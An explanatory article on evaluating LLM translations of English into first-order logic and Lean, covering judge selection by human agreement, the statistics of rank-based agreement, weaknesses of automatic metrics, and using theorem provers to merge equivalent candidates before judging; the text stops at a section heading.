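# Ranking Formal-Logic Outputs with an LLM Judge and Choosing the Judge by Agreement with Human Annotators

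## What it means to judge a logical translation

First-order logic is a formal language for describing objects, their properties and the relations between them. Once the symbols in a formula are defined, it has one exact meaning, and a computer can use fixed rules to work out what follows from a set of formulas. Many systems for reasoning about text therefore use a language model to translate English sentences into formulas, then a theorem prover to derive conclusions from them. The prover has no access to the English, so if the model wrote "some" where the sentence had "every", the prover will correctly apply its rules to the wrong premise.

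Language models make such mistakes and give different formulas on different attempts, so people want a way to rank the formulas. The model that writes the formulas is the generator, and each formula it produces for a given sentence is a candidate. The judge is a language model that scores, compares or ranks the candidates. Developers commonly pick a judge by having people rank a small set of examples and keeping the model that agrees with them most. Before measuring that agreement, people need to define what makes one formula better than another.

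### Reading a formula

"All eels are fish" becomes ∀x(Eel(x) → Fish(x)). *Eel* and *Fish* are predicates, which stand for properties, and x is a variable, a placeholder for any object. The sign ∀ is the quantifier "for all", and the arrow means "if … then". The whole formula reads "for every x, if x is an eel, then x is a fish". A predicate can also relate two things, as in Like(Tom, x), where Tom is a constant, the name of one individual.

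The other quantifier is ∃, "there exists". The remaining signs, the connectives, join or modify smaller formulas:

| Sign | Read as | True when |
|---|---|---|
| ¬A | not A | A is false |
| A ∧ B | A and B | both are true |
| A ∨ B | A or B | at least one is true |
| A ⊕ B | either A or B | exactly one is true |
| A → B | if A then B | A is false, or B is true |
| A ↔ B | A if and only if B | both are true or both are false |

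The row for the arrow causes the most trouble. An "if … then" formula is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so "all eels are fish" is true in a world with no eels. This rule is harmless with ∀ but can cause serious errors with ∃. "Some eels are fish" is ∃x(Eel(x) ∧ Fish(x)). If an arrow replaces the ∧, a single teapot makes the formula true, because a teapot is not an eel.

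Human annotators can also misjudge translations. MALLS, a widely used dataset, pairs about 28,000 English sentences with formulas written by GPT-4, and human annotators checked 1,000 of the pairs. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) examined the annotators' guidelines and found that they accepted ∃x(Turtle(x) → Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x)) as a translation of "A turtle has a shell and can swim". This formula is true whenever there is anything that isn't a turtle.

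### Parsing, equivalence and faithfulness

A candidate translation parses if it follows the grammar of the notation, which requires matching brackets, a quantifier for every variable, and the same number of arguments each time a predicate appears. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check, the corresponding test is whether the statement compiles. Software can run these tests instantly, but passing them is only weak evidence that the translation has the right meaning.

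MALLS supplies a good specimen. One of its sentences is "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities", and the formula beside it was

∀x(Vacation(x) ∧ Relaxing(x) → (BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x))).

This formula parses, but its implication is backwards. It means that every relaxing vacation includes scenery and activities, whereas the sentence means that every vacation with scenery and activities is relaxing. A restful week at home with neither would make the formula false but not the sentence. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) found the error in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, when they audited 100 MALLS entries by hand. Of the 42 formulas they judged wrong, 3 had grammatical errors, which a parser would have caught, and 39 were well formed but had the wrong meaning.

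Two formulas are logically equivalent when they are true in exactly the same situations, however differently they are written. In practice, one of them is usually a reference formula, or gold label, which people have written or approved as a correct translation. Suo and Emami (2026), in *Quizzing the Translation*, split the test for equivalence into two parts. The candidate translation must imply the reference, or it understates, and the reference must imply the candidate, or the candidate overstates.

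The paper's example is "Holding companies hold several companies", for which the experts' reference means that every holding company holds at least one company. Changing the inner ∃ to ∀, and adjusting the connective to suit, gives a candidate that means every holding company holds every company. This candidate parses but greatly overstates the claim. Smatch++, an automatic metric that compares formulas as graphs, still gave it 0.94 out of 1, because such a metric measures similarity and the two formulas look very much alike.

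Two formulas can also be equivalent but differ as text. ∀x(¬Fish(x) → ¬Eel(x)), "whatever is not a fish is not an eel", is a faithful translation of "All eels are fish" and equivalent to the usual formula, though the text differs in several places. Renaming predicates causes another difficulty. In *Assessing the Sensitivity and Alignment of FOL Closeness Metrics*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2025) asked GPT-4o for three translations of the same sentence, and it returned ∀x(Eel(x) → Fish(x)), ∀x(E(x) → F(x)) and ∀x(IsEel(x) → IsFish(x)). Anyone who takes E to mean "is an eel" and F to mean "is a fish" will accept all three, but a solver will not, because it treats E and Eel as unrelated symbols.

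For this reason, Brunello and colleagues use what they call an ontology in their MALLS audit. It lists the permitted symbols and their meanings in plain English. They point out that without one, even a human reader cannot tell whether a formula means the same as the sentence. An ontology also separates two skills that a single score would combine, choosing a vocabulary and getting the logic right once the vocabulary is fixed.

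Faithfulness is the property that people actually care about: the formula states what the sentence states. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, give it an exact form. A sentence has a set of admissible readings, each of which is a formula, and a candidate is faithful if it is equivalent to at least one of them. The phrase "at least one" matters because English is ambiguous. "Every student read a book" can mean

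∀y(Student(y) → ∃x(Book(x) ∧ Read(y,x))),

where the students may have read different books, or

∃x(Book(x) ∧ ∀y(Student(y) → Read(y,x))),

where one book was read by all. Both are legitimate. They are not equivalent, so whichever of them a dataset happens to hold as its reference, a generator that chose the other will fail the equivalence test with a faithful formula.

Equivalence to a reference is therefore a stand-in for faithfulness, and how good a stand-in depends on the reference. Even the expert-written holding-company reference translates "several" as "at least one". A candidate that required two or more companies would be closer to the English but would be marked down for overstating.

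Outright errors are also common. Besides MALLS, Brunello and colleagues audited the 275 validation entries of FOLIO, an expert-written dataset that pairs short stories and conclusions with formulas, and judged 42.5% of the entries wrong. The share of wrong sentences is lower, because an entry can be a whole story of about six sentences and counts as wrong if any one of them is. Assuming one wrong sentence per faulty entry, they estimated that roughly 18% of sentences are wrong. They also marked 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries as ambiguous.

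A proof checker such as Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement it proves is the one the writer meant. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, separates these two questions, and its everyday checks all assume that the formal statement matches its intended meaning. As the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns, a user can name some other statement TheRiemannHypothesis and prove that. When Levent Alpöge released a proof of the real Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean, the certificate in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) listed the correctness of the statement as a separate item. The support for that item was that experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement. A formula that a model has just written has had no such vetting,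 and a judge is a quick but fallible substitute for it.

### Why people rank candidates

The simplest reason to judge logical translations is to choose between them. A generator that samples its output often produces several different formulas for one sentence, and the prover needs a single formula. If the judge can identify the best one, the system becomes more accurate without any change to the generator.

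Judging translations also lets researchers compare generators. They have mostly done this by counting how many of each model's formulas are equivalent to the reference formulas, but faulty references distort the count. On the original FOLIO validation entries, Brunello and colleagues measured 50.9% accuracy for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 48.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. After the formulas and vocabularies were corrected, the figures rose to 74.2% and 61.5%, widening the gap from 2.5 points to nearly 13. A judge that checks each formula against the sentence itself can avoid the problem of faulty references, provided that its own errors do not favour one generator over another.

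Verdicts can also filter training data. In the same audit, a judge answered "yes", "no" or "?" for each formula in the two datasets. About half of the formulas got a "yes", and more than 97% of those were correct, which is clean enough to train on. But keeping only the "yes" group discards the other half of the data, which may well contain most of the hard sentences, so a generator trained on that group would have too few of them to learn from.

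Finally, rankings can be used to test metrics that need less compute than a judge, which requires a model call for every verdict. Thatikonda and colleagues ranked GPT-4o's candidates with six automatic metrics and compared each ranking with that of a judge, a model they had chosen in a small trial against human rankings of 87 examples. Of the six metrics used individually, BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their word representations, came closest to the judge. This result measures agreement with the judge, so any mistake the judge makes regularly becomes part of the standard. Suo and Emami avoided this problem by testing metrics directly against 434 model translations that experts had audited, but this takes much more expert time.

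A calibration set is a small set of human-labelled examples used to choose a judge or correct its results, after which the judge labels everything else. Brunello and colleagues recommend one whenever their method is applied to a new dataset or model. The method relies on judges rarely rejecting correct formulas. Gemma rejected about 3% of them on FOLIO, but Brunello and colleagues do not assume that this will hold elsewhere.

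### With a reference formula and without one

People who use a model to judge logical translations may ask it quite different questions. In their prompt, Thatikonda and colleagues give the judge a reference formula and three candidates, and ask it to rank the candidates by similarity to the reference. The prompt doesn't include the English sentence, so the judge only compares formulas. If the reference has its implication backwards, the best-ranked candidate will probably have it backwards too.

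In the FOLIO and MALLS audit, Brunello and colleagues gave the judge the sentence, the ontology and one candidate, but no reference formula, and asked whether the candidate captured the sentence correctly and completely. The judge could answer "?" for ambiguous sentences or when in doubt. Judging without a reference is harder because the judge has to work out what the English means before it can assess the logic, and it may misread the sentence in the same way as the generator did. New sentences have no reference formula, so they can only be judged this way.

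If a model agrees well with people when both rank candidates against a reference formula, that agreement is evidence about how well the model compares formulas. It does not establish that the model can recognize a faithful translation from the sentence alone. When a reference exists and the candidates share its vocabulary, a solver can often settle equivalence without a judge. A judge with a reference is therefore useful mostly for comparing candidates that use different predicate names and for assessing how wrong a candidate is.

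"Similarity to the reference" is also an imprecise criterion. All three of GPT-4o's eel formulas are faithful under the obvious reading of their symbols, so people have to rank them by something else, such as how readable the predicate names are. A judge that agrees with their ranking is therefore matching a preference about notation.

The last choice is how many candidates the judge sees at once. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language models as judges, defines pointwise judging as assessing one candidate at a time, pairwise judging as comparing two, and listwise judging as assessing more than two together. It treats the form of the answer separately. The judge can score each candidate, put the candidates in order, or select the best. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds yes-or-no questions, the form closest to the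 audit's three-way verdict.

The eel prompt is listwise, so the judge ranks the candidates, while the audit was pointwise. Whichever format is more accurate, a pointwise judge can reject every candidate for a sentence, whereas a listwise judge has to rank one first even when all three of the generator's formulas are wrong.

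## A worked case: choosing a judge with 87 human-ranked examples

Thatikonda and colleagues chose the judge for their test of six automatic metrics by the common method of keeping the model that agreed best with human rankings of 87 examples.

### From three formulas to a yardstick

GPT-4o wrote three formulas for each sentence. The researchers discarded every set that contained duplicates, which left 728 records from FOLIO and 402 from MALLS, each with a reference formula and three candidates. This was sensible because identical formulas can't be ranked meaningfully, but it left only sentences for which GPT-4o wrote three different formulas. If GPT-4o wrote the same wrong formula three times, the sentence was dropped, so the study did not test whether a judge would notice that kind of mistake.

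Three annotators then ranked the candidates in 87 of the FOLIO records by comparing them with the reference. Three models, GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, ranked the same records. The researchers measured each model's distance from the human rankings by root mean square error (RMSE), where lower is better. o3-mini scored 0.65, GPT-4o 0.87 and Gemini 0.89, so the researchers used o3-mini's rankings to evaluate the metrics. With only 87 records, part of its lead could be luck. The trial also included no MALLS records, so using o3-mini's rankings there assumes that it does equally well on a different dataset.

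All three models came out in 2024 and early 2025, and today's models are far stronger, so these scores are no guide to which judge to use now. But people still choose judges in much the same way, and the study's weak points can recur with any model.

One limit is that GPT-4o was both the generator and a candidate judge. Judges sometimes favour their own writing, but GPT-4o had written all three outputs being ranked, so this bias could have changed their order only by favouring the output most typical of GPT-4o. GPT-4o was not selected as the judge, so any such bias did not affect the metrics. A more lasting limit is that every output came from one generator. Another model may make different mistakes, and o3-mini may be better or worse at spotting them.

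### What an RMSE of 0.65 means

RMSE on ranks is the square root of the average squared difference between the judge's rank and the human rank for each candidate. If people rank three candidates 1, 2, 3 and the judge ranks them 2, 1, 3, the differences are 1, −1 and 0. Their squares add up to 2, so the average is 0.67 and the RMSE is 0.82.

Three candidates can come in six orders, which give only four different errors:

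| Judge's ranks, when people gave 1, 2, 3 | Sum of squared differences | RMSE | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 or 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 2, 3, 1 or 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 1.41 | −0.5 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 8 | 1.63 | −1 |

Spearman correlation is a common measure of agreement between two rankings. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order.

These calculations are not from the paper, and they assume that neither people nor the judge give ties. A judge that ranked at random would produce each of the six orders equally often. The squared differences would then add up to 4 per record on average, or 4/3 per candidate. If a researcher pools the errors from all records before taking the root, the chance-level RMSE is the square root of 4/3, or about 1.155. If the researcher instead calculates an RMSE for each record and averages the results, the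 chance level is about 1.02. o3-mini's 0.65 is 44% below chance on the first method and 36% below on the second.

If the errors are pooled, RMSE converts directly into Spearman correlation. For three candidates, the correlation on one record is 1 minus a quarter of the summed squares, so over many records

mean Spearman correlation = 1 − 0.75 × RMSE².

This gives about 0.68 for o3-mini, 0.43 for GPT-4o and 0.41 for Gemini. If the published figures are averages of per-record values, these correlations are upper limits, because the average of squared numbers is never smaller than the square of the original numbers' average.

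Anyone using a judge to select a formula needs to know its top-1 accuracy, which is how often it ranks the best candidate first. A correlation of 0.68 doesn't provide this, and the RMSE barely constrains it. With errors pooled, an RMSE of 0.65 means that the squared differences add up to about 110 over the 87 records. Swapping two neighbouring candidates adds 2 to that sum, so o3-mini could have made 55 such swaps and ranked the other 32 records perfectly. Its top-1 accuracy would then be 100% if every swap was between second and third place, but 37% if every swap was between first and second, barely above the 33% expected from random choice.

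RMSE also favours rankings with ties. A program that gives every candidate the middle rank, 2, always has an RMSE of 0.82 against a strict human ranking, because its differences are 1, 0 and −1 in some order. That is better than GPT-4o's 0.87 or Gemini's 0.89, although the program provides no information. With pooled errors, a judge that gives a strict order beats this program only if its mean Spearman correlation is above 0.5, and only o3-mini of the three judges achieved that. GPT-4o and Gemini still did better than random ranking. Anyone who compares judges by RMSE should either forbid ties or report a second measure that gives no credit for them.

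### What the annotators and the judge were ranking

The figure showing the judge's prompt also includes an output, [1,3,2], which ranks the third candidate second even though it is an exact copy of the reference. All three annotators gave [3,2,1], ranking the copy first and the output's top-ranked candidate last. The differences between the two rankings are −2, 1 and 1, so the RMSE is 1.41 and the Spearman correlation is −0.5.

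One record is weak evidence about the average, and the output may mainly illustrate the format. But if it is a real verdict, the judge failed at the easiest kind of comparison, one that a simple text search would get right.

A list such as [2,3,1] can be read in two ways. It could give the rank of each candidate in turn, which makes the third candidate the best, or it could list the candidates from best to worst, which makes the second one the best. The two readings are the same for [1,3,2] and [3,2,1], so the 1.41 stands either way. On records where they differ, a judge that ranked perfectly but used the wrong convention would also score 1.41. A prompt therefore needs to state the convention, and its example should be one where the two readings differ.

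A harder problem is that the annotators were instructed to rank by preference. This was reasonable, because preference gives a full ranking of every record, whereas a strict test of correctness would leave three formulas unordered if all were faithful or all were wrong. But the resulting rank mixes meaning with notation, and readers can't tell from it which one decided the order.

An example in the instructions shows how the two can conflict. It gives rank 2 to a contrapositive, which rewrites "if A then B" as the equivalent "if not B then not A". The lower rank makes sense for measuring closeness, since the contrapositive looks less like the reference and is harder to read, but it makes less sense for finding correct translations. A judge that put the contrapositive first because it recognized the equivalence would be penalized with an error of at least 0.82 on that record.

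So o3-mini may have won because it was better at logic, because it shared the annotators' taste in notation, or both. A separate experiment gives some evidence about its logic. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, Brunello and colleagues gave models a sentence and seven shuffled formulas: the reference, an equivalent rewriting of it, three versions with one small logical change each, and two forms of its negation. The models had to rank the formulas by how close they were in meaning to the sentence. The researchers accepted the reference and its rewriting in either order, so preferring the notation of one over the other did not affect the result.

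On 1,565 FOLIO sentences, o3-mini put the reference and its rewriting in the top two places 94% of the time, compared with about 5% for a random ranking. In 82% of cases it also put both negations at the bottom. The figures for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, were 64% and 44%. This is good evidence that o3-mini could detect logical differences, and that models of the time differed greatly in this ability.

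This evidence applies only partly here. The seven formulas used the same predicate names, and software had made the changes, whereas GPT-4o chose new names and made its own kinds of mistake. Brunello and colleagues also gave the model the sentence and did not mark any formula as the reference, while the judge's prompt left out the sentence and marked a reference. The annotators and the judge ranked against the same references, and a later audit by Brunello and colleagues found that many of FOLIO's references were wrong. A faulty reference can mislead both in the same way without lowering their agreement.

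### Testing the metrics

Once o3-mini had ranked the candidates, the researchers tested each metric the same way they had tested the judges. They used the metric to score the three candidates in each record against the reference, ranked them by score, and calculated the RMSE between that ranking and o3-mini's.

Of the six metrics, BERTScore came closest to o3-mini's rankings, with an RMSE of 0.85 on FOLIO. The logical equivalence score, a metric that came with the MALLS dataset, had an RMSE of 1.13. If the errors are pooled and there are no ties, these figures correspond to Spearman correlations of about 0.46 and 0.04. BERTScore agreed with o3-mini about as well as GPT-4o had agreed with people, while the logical equivalence score did barely better than chance. Combining metrics gave better agreement than any single metric.

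The metric named after logical equivalence does not test logical equivalence in the ordinary sense, which makes its poor result less surprising. Brunello and colleagues explain that it first pairs the predicates in the two formulas, adding a dummy predicate where one formula has more than the other. It then tries every combination of true and false for the predicates, ignoring the quantifiers, and counts how often the two formulas have the same truth value.

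They give the example "Every country located in EU is an EU country". The reference is

∀x(Country(x) ∧ InEU(x) → EUCountry(x)),

and a model might write

∀y(CountryInEU(y) → EUCountry(y)).

The metric pairs InEU with CountryInEU, and Country with a dummy. Three pairs allow eight combinations of true and false, and the formulas agree in seven of them, so an acceptable translation scores 0.875. If the model had kept the original predicates and only changed ∀ to ∃, it would have had a perfect score of 1, even though changing "every" to "some" greatly changes the meaning.

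Ties could also have affected the RMSE of 1.13. With two predicates there are only four combinations, so the score can take only five values, and candidates will often tie. The effect of a tie depends on how the researchers turn it into ranks. When all three candidates tie, the RMSE is 0.82 if each gets the middle rank and 1.29 if each gets rank 1. The logical equivalence score may therefore look worse than it is, and its correlation of 0.04 is less reliable than BERTScore's 0.46.

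In the study's other experiment, which did not need a judge, the researchers changed either a logical operator or some of the text in reference formulas and measured how far each metric's score fell. A good metric's score should fall sharply when the change alters the meaning and only slightly when it harmlessly renames a predicate.

Swapping the quantifiers barely changed most of the metrics. Changing the formula's structure greatly affected Smatch++, and the logical equivalence score was sensitive only to certain operators. BLEU, which counts the short runs of symbols that two texts share, was oversensitive to changes in the text.

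BLEU can penalize a harmless change of names much more than a serious error. It compares runs of one, two, three and four symbols and combines the four results. The formula ∀x(Eel(x) → Fish(x)) has 13 symbols if each name, sign and bracket counts as one. Changing ∀ to ∃ is a serious error, but it affects only the runs that include the first symbol, so BLEU is still 0.91. Renaming Eel to E and Fish to F breaks many more runs, and BLEU falls to 0.48.

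Suo and Emami later found the same weakness with different data. They altered FOLIO formulas and used a theorem prover to check each one's relation to the original. On swapped quantifiers, the logical equivalence score separated altered formulas from correct ones no better than chance. BERTScore averaged 0.73 on formulas that had lost some content but kept their overall structure, and 0.82 on weaker formulas whose structure was also broken, for instance by changing an outer "every" to "some". Suo and Emami count broken structure as the worse error, but it often changes only one symbol, while losing content can remove a whole part of the formula.

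### How the judge's errors reach the metrics

BERTScore's first-place ranking depends on how well o3-mini judges, but the perturbation results don't, because the researchers knew what they had changed in each formula.

The record in the prompt figure shows how a judge's error can distort the scores of the metrics compared against it. Suppose the judge really ranked the candidates [1,3,2], and a metric ranks them [3,2,1], as the three annotators did. The metric is penalized for agreeing with the annotators, with an RMSE of 1.41 against the judge, while a metric that repeats the judge's mistake has an RMSE of 0. All metrics that compare formulas as text give an exact copy their highest score, and if there are no ties, any metric that ranks the copy first has an RMSE of at least 0.82 on this record.

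Random mistakes of this kind would mostly make all the metrics look worse, but systematic mistakes are more harmful because they can change which metric comes out on top. If o3-mini tends to rank outputs with familiar predicate names higher even when the logic is wrong, a metric that gives familiar names higher scores will match its rankings. More records would not help, because the judge would repeat the same mistake.

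The correlations show how much room this leaves. Suppose that o3-mini agrees with people on all the FOLIO records as well as it did on the 87, a correlation of 0.68. BERTScore's correlation with o3-mini is 0.46. If BERTScore agrees with people only through what it shares with the judge, its correlation with people is the product of the two, about 0.31. But the mistakes may be related. When two correlations are a and b, the third must lie between

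ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

For BERTScore, this range runs from −0.34 to 0.96. These are mathematical limits, and the true value is unlikely to be near either end, but the range is far too wide to establish that BERTScore is the metric closest to human rankings. The researchers have the annotators' rankings of the 87 records, so they could compare each metric with those directly. This would be a small test, but the judge's errors could not affect it.

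Suo and Emami, who propose a rival metric, tested metrics on different data, a set of expert-audited translations from GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model. They measured how often each metric scores a correct translation higher than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. BERTScore came last with 0.67, while the logical equivalence score got 0.80 and Smatch++ got 0.81. BERTScore and the logical equivalence score are in the opposite order in the comparison with o3-mini. However, only 10 of the 185 translations were incorrect, so the margins of error are wide, and the ranges for these two metrics overlap.

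The average scores show the same pattern. BERTScore averaged 0.89 for correct translations and 0.82 for those with major errors, a small gap, while the logical equivalence score averaged 0.89 and 0.62. Correct translations that used different predicate names from the reference averaged 0.81 on BERTScore, slightly lower than translations with major errors.

Both sets of results may be right, since the studies tested different things. Thatikonda and colleagues tested whether a metric ranks three GPT-4o formulas in the same order as o3-mini, which they had chosen for its agreement with human preferences. Wording and notation can determine much of that order. Suo and Emami tested whether a metric separates correct formulas from incorrect ones, mostly in cases where the predicate names already matched. BERTScore may be useful for predicting which of several formulas a reader would prefer, but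 it would be poor at filtering out incorrect formulas before they reach a theorem prover.

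## Settling what a solver can settle before the judge is asked

A theorem prover can do some of this filtering itself. It has no access to the English, but it can prove how one formula relates to another, which a judge can only estimate. It therefore makes sense to run the solver first and ask the judge only about what remains:

1. Reject candidates that do not parse.
2. Rewrite the others in a shared vocabulary, in which each property or relation has one name and a fixed number of arguments.
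3. Test each pair of candidates for implication in both directions. If there is a reference formula, test each candidate against it too.
4. Merge candidates that imply each other.
5. Send the judge one member of each group.

Apart from the comparison with a reference, all of this also works on new sentences.

### Parsing and matching names

Parsing removes few candidates in first-order logic. Of the 450 translations that Suo and Emami collected, 434 parsed. Lean is stricter, because a statement must also use the library's definitions correctly. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate 227 statements from university textbooks. GPT-5.2's translations compiled 24% of the time in a single attempt, and 89% of the time when it could read the compiler's errors and try again. But the share of compiled translations that two judge models both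 accepted fell from 83% to 63%. Compiling is therefore weaker evidence of a good translation when the generator keeps revising until it compiles. Translations by Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, compiled 96% of the time in one attempt, so compiling may soon remove few candidates in Lean too.

The formulas must share a vocabulary before any implication test, because a solver treats different names as unrelated symbols. Brunello and colleagues point out that both formulas need the same signature, meaning the same predicates, constants and numbers of arguments.

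The safest solution is to give the generator the vocabulary in advance. When Suo and Emami did this, every predicate matched the reference exactly. With names chosen by the models, 71–78% of the translations used names that differed from the reference, and automatic matching resolved only 59–65% of the differing symbols. In *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs*, Vossel, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2025) tested equivalence before and after matching names, which helps separate naming errors from logical ones.

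A wrong match can be worse than no match. In one of the 87 records that Thatikonda and colleagues had people rank, all three candidates start with "if x does not want to be addicted to caffeine" and end with Knows(…), ¬Unaware(…) and Aware(…) respectively, where the dots stand for "caffeine is a drug". The reference ends with ¬AwareThatDrug(…). Suo and Emami's matcher pairs names whose similarity is above a threshold, and "Unaware" looks a lot like "Aware". A matcher that paired Unaware with AwareThatDrug would certify the ¬Unaware candidate as equivalent to the reference, although the two conclusions are opposites.

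If someone instead defines Unaware as "not Aware" and treats Knows as another name for Aware, the three candidates become equivalent. The solver would merge them into one group, leaving the judge nothing to rank. Yet all three annotators gave the same ranking, with the Aware version first. Their agreement on this record was about wording, so a judge that matched it would not have shown any skill in logic.

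### Testing for implication

To test whether formula A implies formula B, a prover assumes that A is true and B is false, and looks for a contradiction. Vossel and colleagues test equivalence in a single step, using the solver Z3 to check whether "A if and only if B" can ever be false. Testing each direction separately takes a little longer but also shows which formula is stronger. *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing* (Funakura, Kim and Mineshima, 2025) shows why this is useful with two incorrect translations that both score 0.5 on an overlap-based metric. One is too specific but still implies the reference, while the other confuses who did what and neither implies the reference nor is implied by it.

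Given enough time and memory, a complete prover will find a proof if A implies B, but it may search forever if A does not. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide every case. Users therefore set a time limit and need to allow for three results: a proof, a counterexample, or no answer. Counting "no answer" as "no implication" would be a mistake, because A may imply B even if the prover ran out of time before finding a proof.

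Timeouts are rarely a problem for short sentences. Suo and Emami allowed five seconds per test, and in one experiment none of their 14,293 tests on altered FOLIO formulas timed out. Longer formulas and extra background assumptions make timeouts more likely.

Merging equivalent candidates saves calls to the judge. It also prevents some inconsistent verdicts within a set of candidates, because the judge sees only one member of each equivalent group. When Zhang and colleagues had two stronger models review GPT-5.2's work as a judge, the reviewers found ten cases in which it accepted one translation and rejected an essentially identical one. Lean proved nine of these pairs equivalent. In one pair the text was identical, but GPT-5.2 graded one copy 10 out of 10 and the other 2. These pairs came from a search for mistakes, so they don't show how often a judge contradicts itself this way.

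The choice of member can still matter. The same review attributed 20 of GPT-5.2's rejections to statements being written in an equivalent but unusual way, so it is sensible to send the most conventional version.

### An example: "exactly one of"

Another record that the annotators ranked has the reference

∀x(Outside(x, solarSystem) ⊕ In(x, solarSystem)),

which means that everything is either outside the solar system or in it, but not both. GPT-4o's three candidates were

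- "or": ∀x(OutsideSolarSystem(x) ∨ InSolarSystem(x))
- a tautology, which is a formula that is always true: ∀x(¬InSolarSystem(x) ∨ InSolarSystem(x))
- "not both": ∀x(¬(OutsideSolarSystem(x) ∧ InSolarSystem(x)))

The reference's predicates take two arguments and the candidates' predicates take one. Suo and Emami say that their method does not detect this kind of change, so someone has to define OutsideSolarSystem(x) as Outside(x, solarSystem), and do the same for In. All four formulas can then use Outside(x) and In(x), and every object falls into one of four cases:

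| Outside(x) | In(x) | Reference | "Or" | "Not both" | Tautology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | false | true |
| true | false | true | true | true | true |
| false | true | true | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | true | true |

In both rows where the reference is true, "or" and "not both" are also true, so the reference implies each of them. Neither implies the reference, because "or" allows an object to be both outside and in, and "not both" allows it to be neither. The same two cases show that "or" and "not both" do not imply each other.

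The tautology is true in every row, so it gives no information about the solar system. Comparing it with the reference would not reveal this, because the reference implies all three candidates and none of them implies the reference. The solver also has to test each candidate on its own by checking whether it can be false. It should also check whether each candidate can be true, since a contradiction implies everything.

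The solver can now rank the tautology last because it keeps none of the reference's meaning, while "or" and "not both" each keep part of it. Two annotators also ranked the tautology last, but the third put it above "not both", a mistake the solver could have corrected.

The solver cannot rank the other two, because each keeps a different part of the meaning. The "or" version lets a prover conclude that anything not outside the solar system is in it, while the "not both" version lets it conclude that anything in the solar system is not outside it. The judge has to decide which loss is worse, and all three annotators preferred "or". Anyone who needs a correct premise should instead reject all three candidates and rerun the generator, because the solver has shown that none is equivalent to the reference.

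Suo and Emami's own metric, SIV, uses a prover to give partial credit. It uses the reference to derive statements that a good candidate should imply and statements that it should not, then tests each one. A candidate for "Every car has a black, round wheel" should imply five statements. One that omits "black" implies three of them and none of the forbidden ones, and scores 0.75 out of 1. SIV averaged 0.80 on real translations that were correct and 0.20 on those with major errors.

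This can separate candidates that plain implication cannot order, but it weights every statement equally, which is itself a judgement about what matters. It can also miss errors that none of its statements cover. One translation changed "if" to "if and only if" and still scored a perfect 1, although testing implication in both directions would have shown it was too strong.

### Certifying equivalence in Lean

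Mutual implication is too weak a test for merging Lean statements. Any two theorems in Mathlib, Lean's main library, imply each other, because a prover can ignore the assumption and prove the conclusion directly. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Better provers make this problem worse. When GPT-5.6 Sol was allowed to use any proof, it proved both directions for 45 of 104 pairs that were not equivalent in meaning.

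BEq (Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence) deals with this by limiting the steps a proof can use. It certifies two statements as equivalent if it can prove each from the other using those steps. To check one direction, according to *ITPEval* (2026), a program creates a new Lean file, states one theorem as an assumption and the other as the goal, and runs the restricted search.

The original version first looks for a single fact that proves the goal, then lets a language model try short proofs using only eleven permitted commands. This version also checks that the proof mentions the assumed statement. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEq+, which replaces the language model with fixed strategies, so it gives the same result each time.

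These restrictions do not always work, because a proof can mention the assumption without needing it. Li and colleagues built 100 non-equivalent pairs, many of them designed to exploit this weakness, and BEq+ accepted 54. Their own system, which checks each step of the finished proof, accepted none.

On a set of 1,303 more ordinary pairs, 95.8% of the pairs that BEq+ accepted were equivalent, but it found only 61.8% of all the equivalent pairs. The new system made no false acceptances and found 65.6%. These figures use labels that the researchers had corrected. They reviewed many of those labels because their own tools had not certified the pairs, which may bias the results in their system's favor. The new system also did better on the original labels, by a similarly small margin.

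BEq+ therefore failed to certify more than a third of the equivalent pairs. A missing certificate means only that the search found no proof. The statements may differ, or the proof may need a step that the rules do not allow. Showing that they differ requires separate evidence, such as a case where one is true and the other false.

Zhang and colleagues used BEq to cross-check their two judges. They took 40 translations that the judges had accepted and an expert had confirmed, and paired each with other accepted translations of the same textbook statement. BEq certified 113 of the 183 pairs, or 62%. It certified all 46 pairs that differed only superficially and 67 of the 137 pairs with larger differences. The other 70 pairs are unresolved.

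The 113 certificates support the judges' acceptances, since each links a translation to one that an expert had approved. The other 70 pairs (38%) provide little evidence either way, so their share should not be read as the judges' error rate. BEq+ certified about 62% of the pairs known to be equivalent in the SemantEq test, and it might certify a similar share here even if nearly all 183 pairs were equivalent. This comparison is rough, because the two studies used different versions of BEq and different mathematics.

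For ranking, merging two candidates that differ is a worse error than failing to merge two that are equivalent. A wrong merge may discard the only faithful candidate, while a missed merge only gives the judge one more formula to read. Pairs the solver cannot resolve should therefore stay separate, and a strict test that misses many equivalences is better than a lenient one that wrongly merges some candidates.

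### Should formal evidence inform the judge or overrule it?

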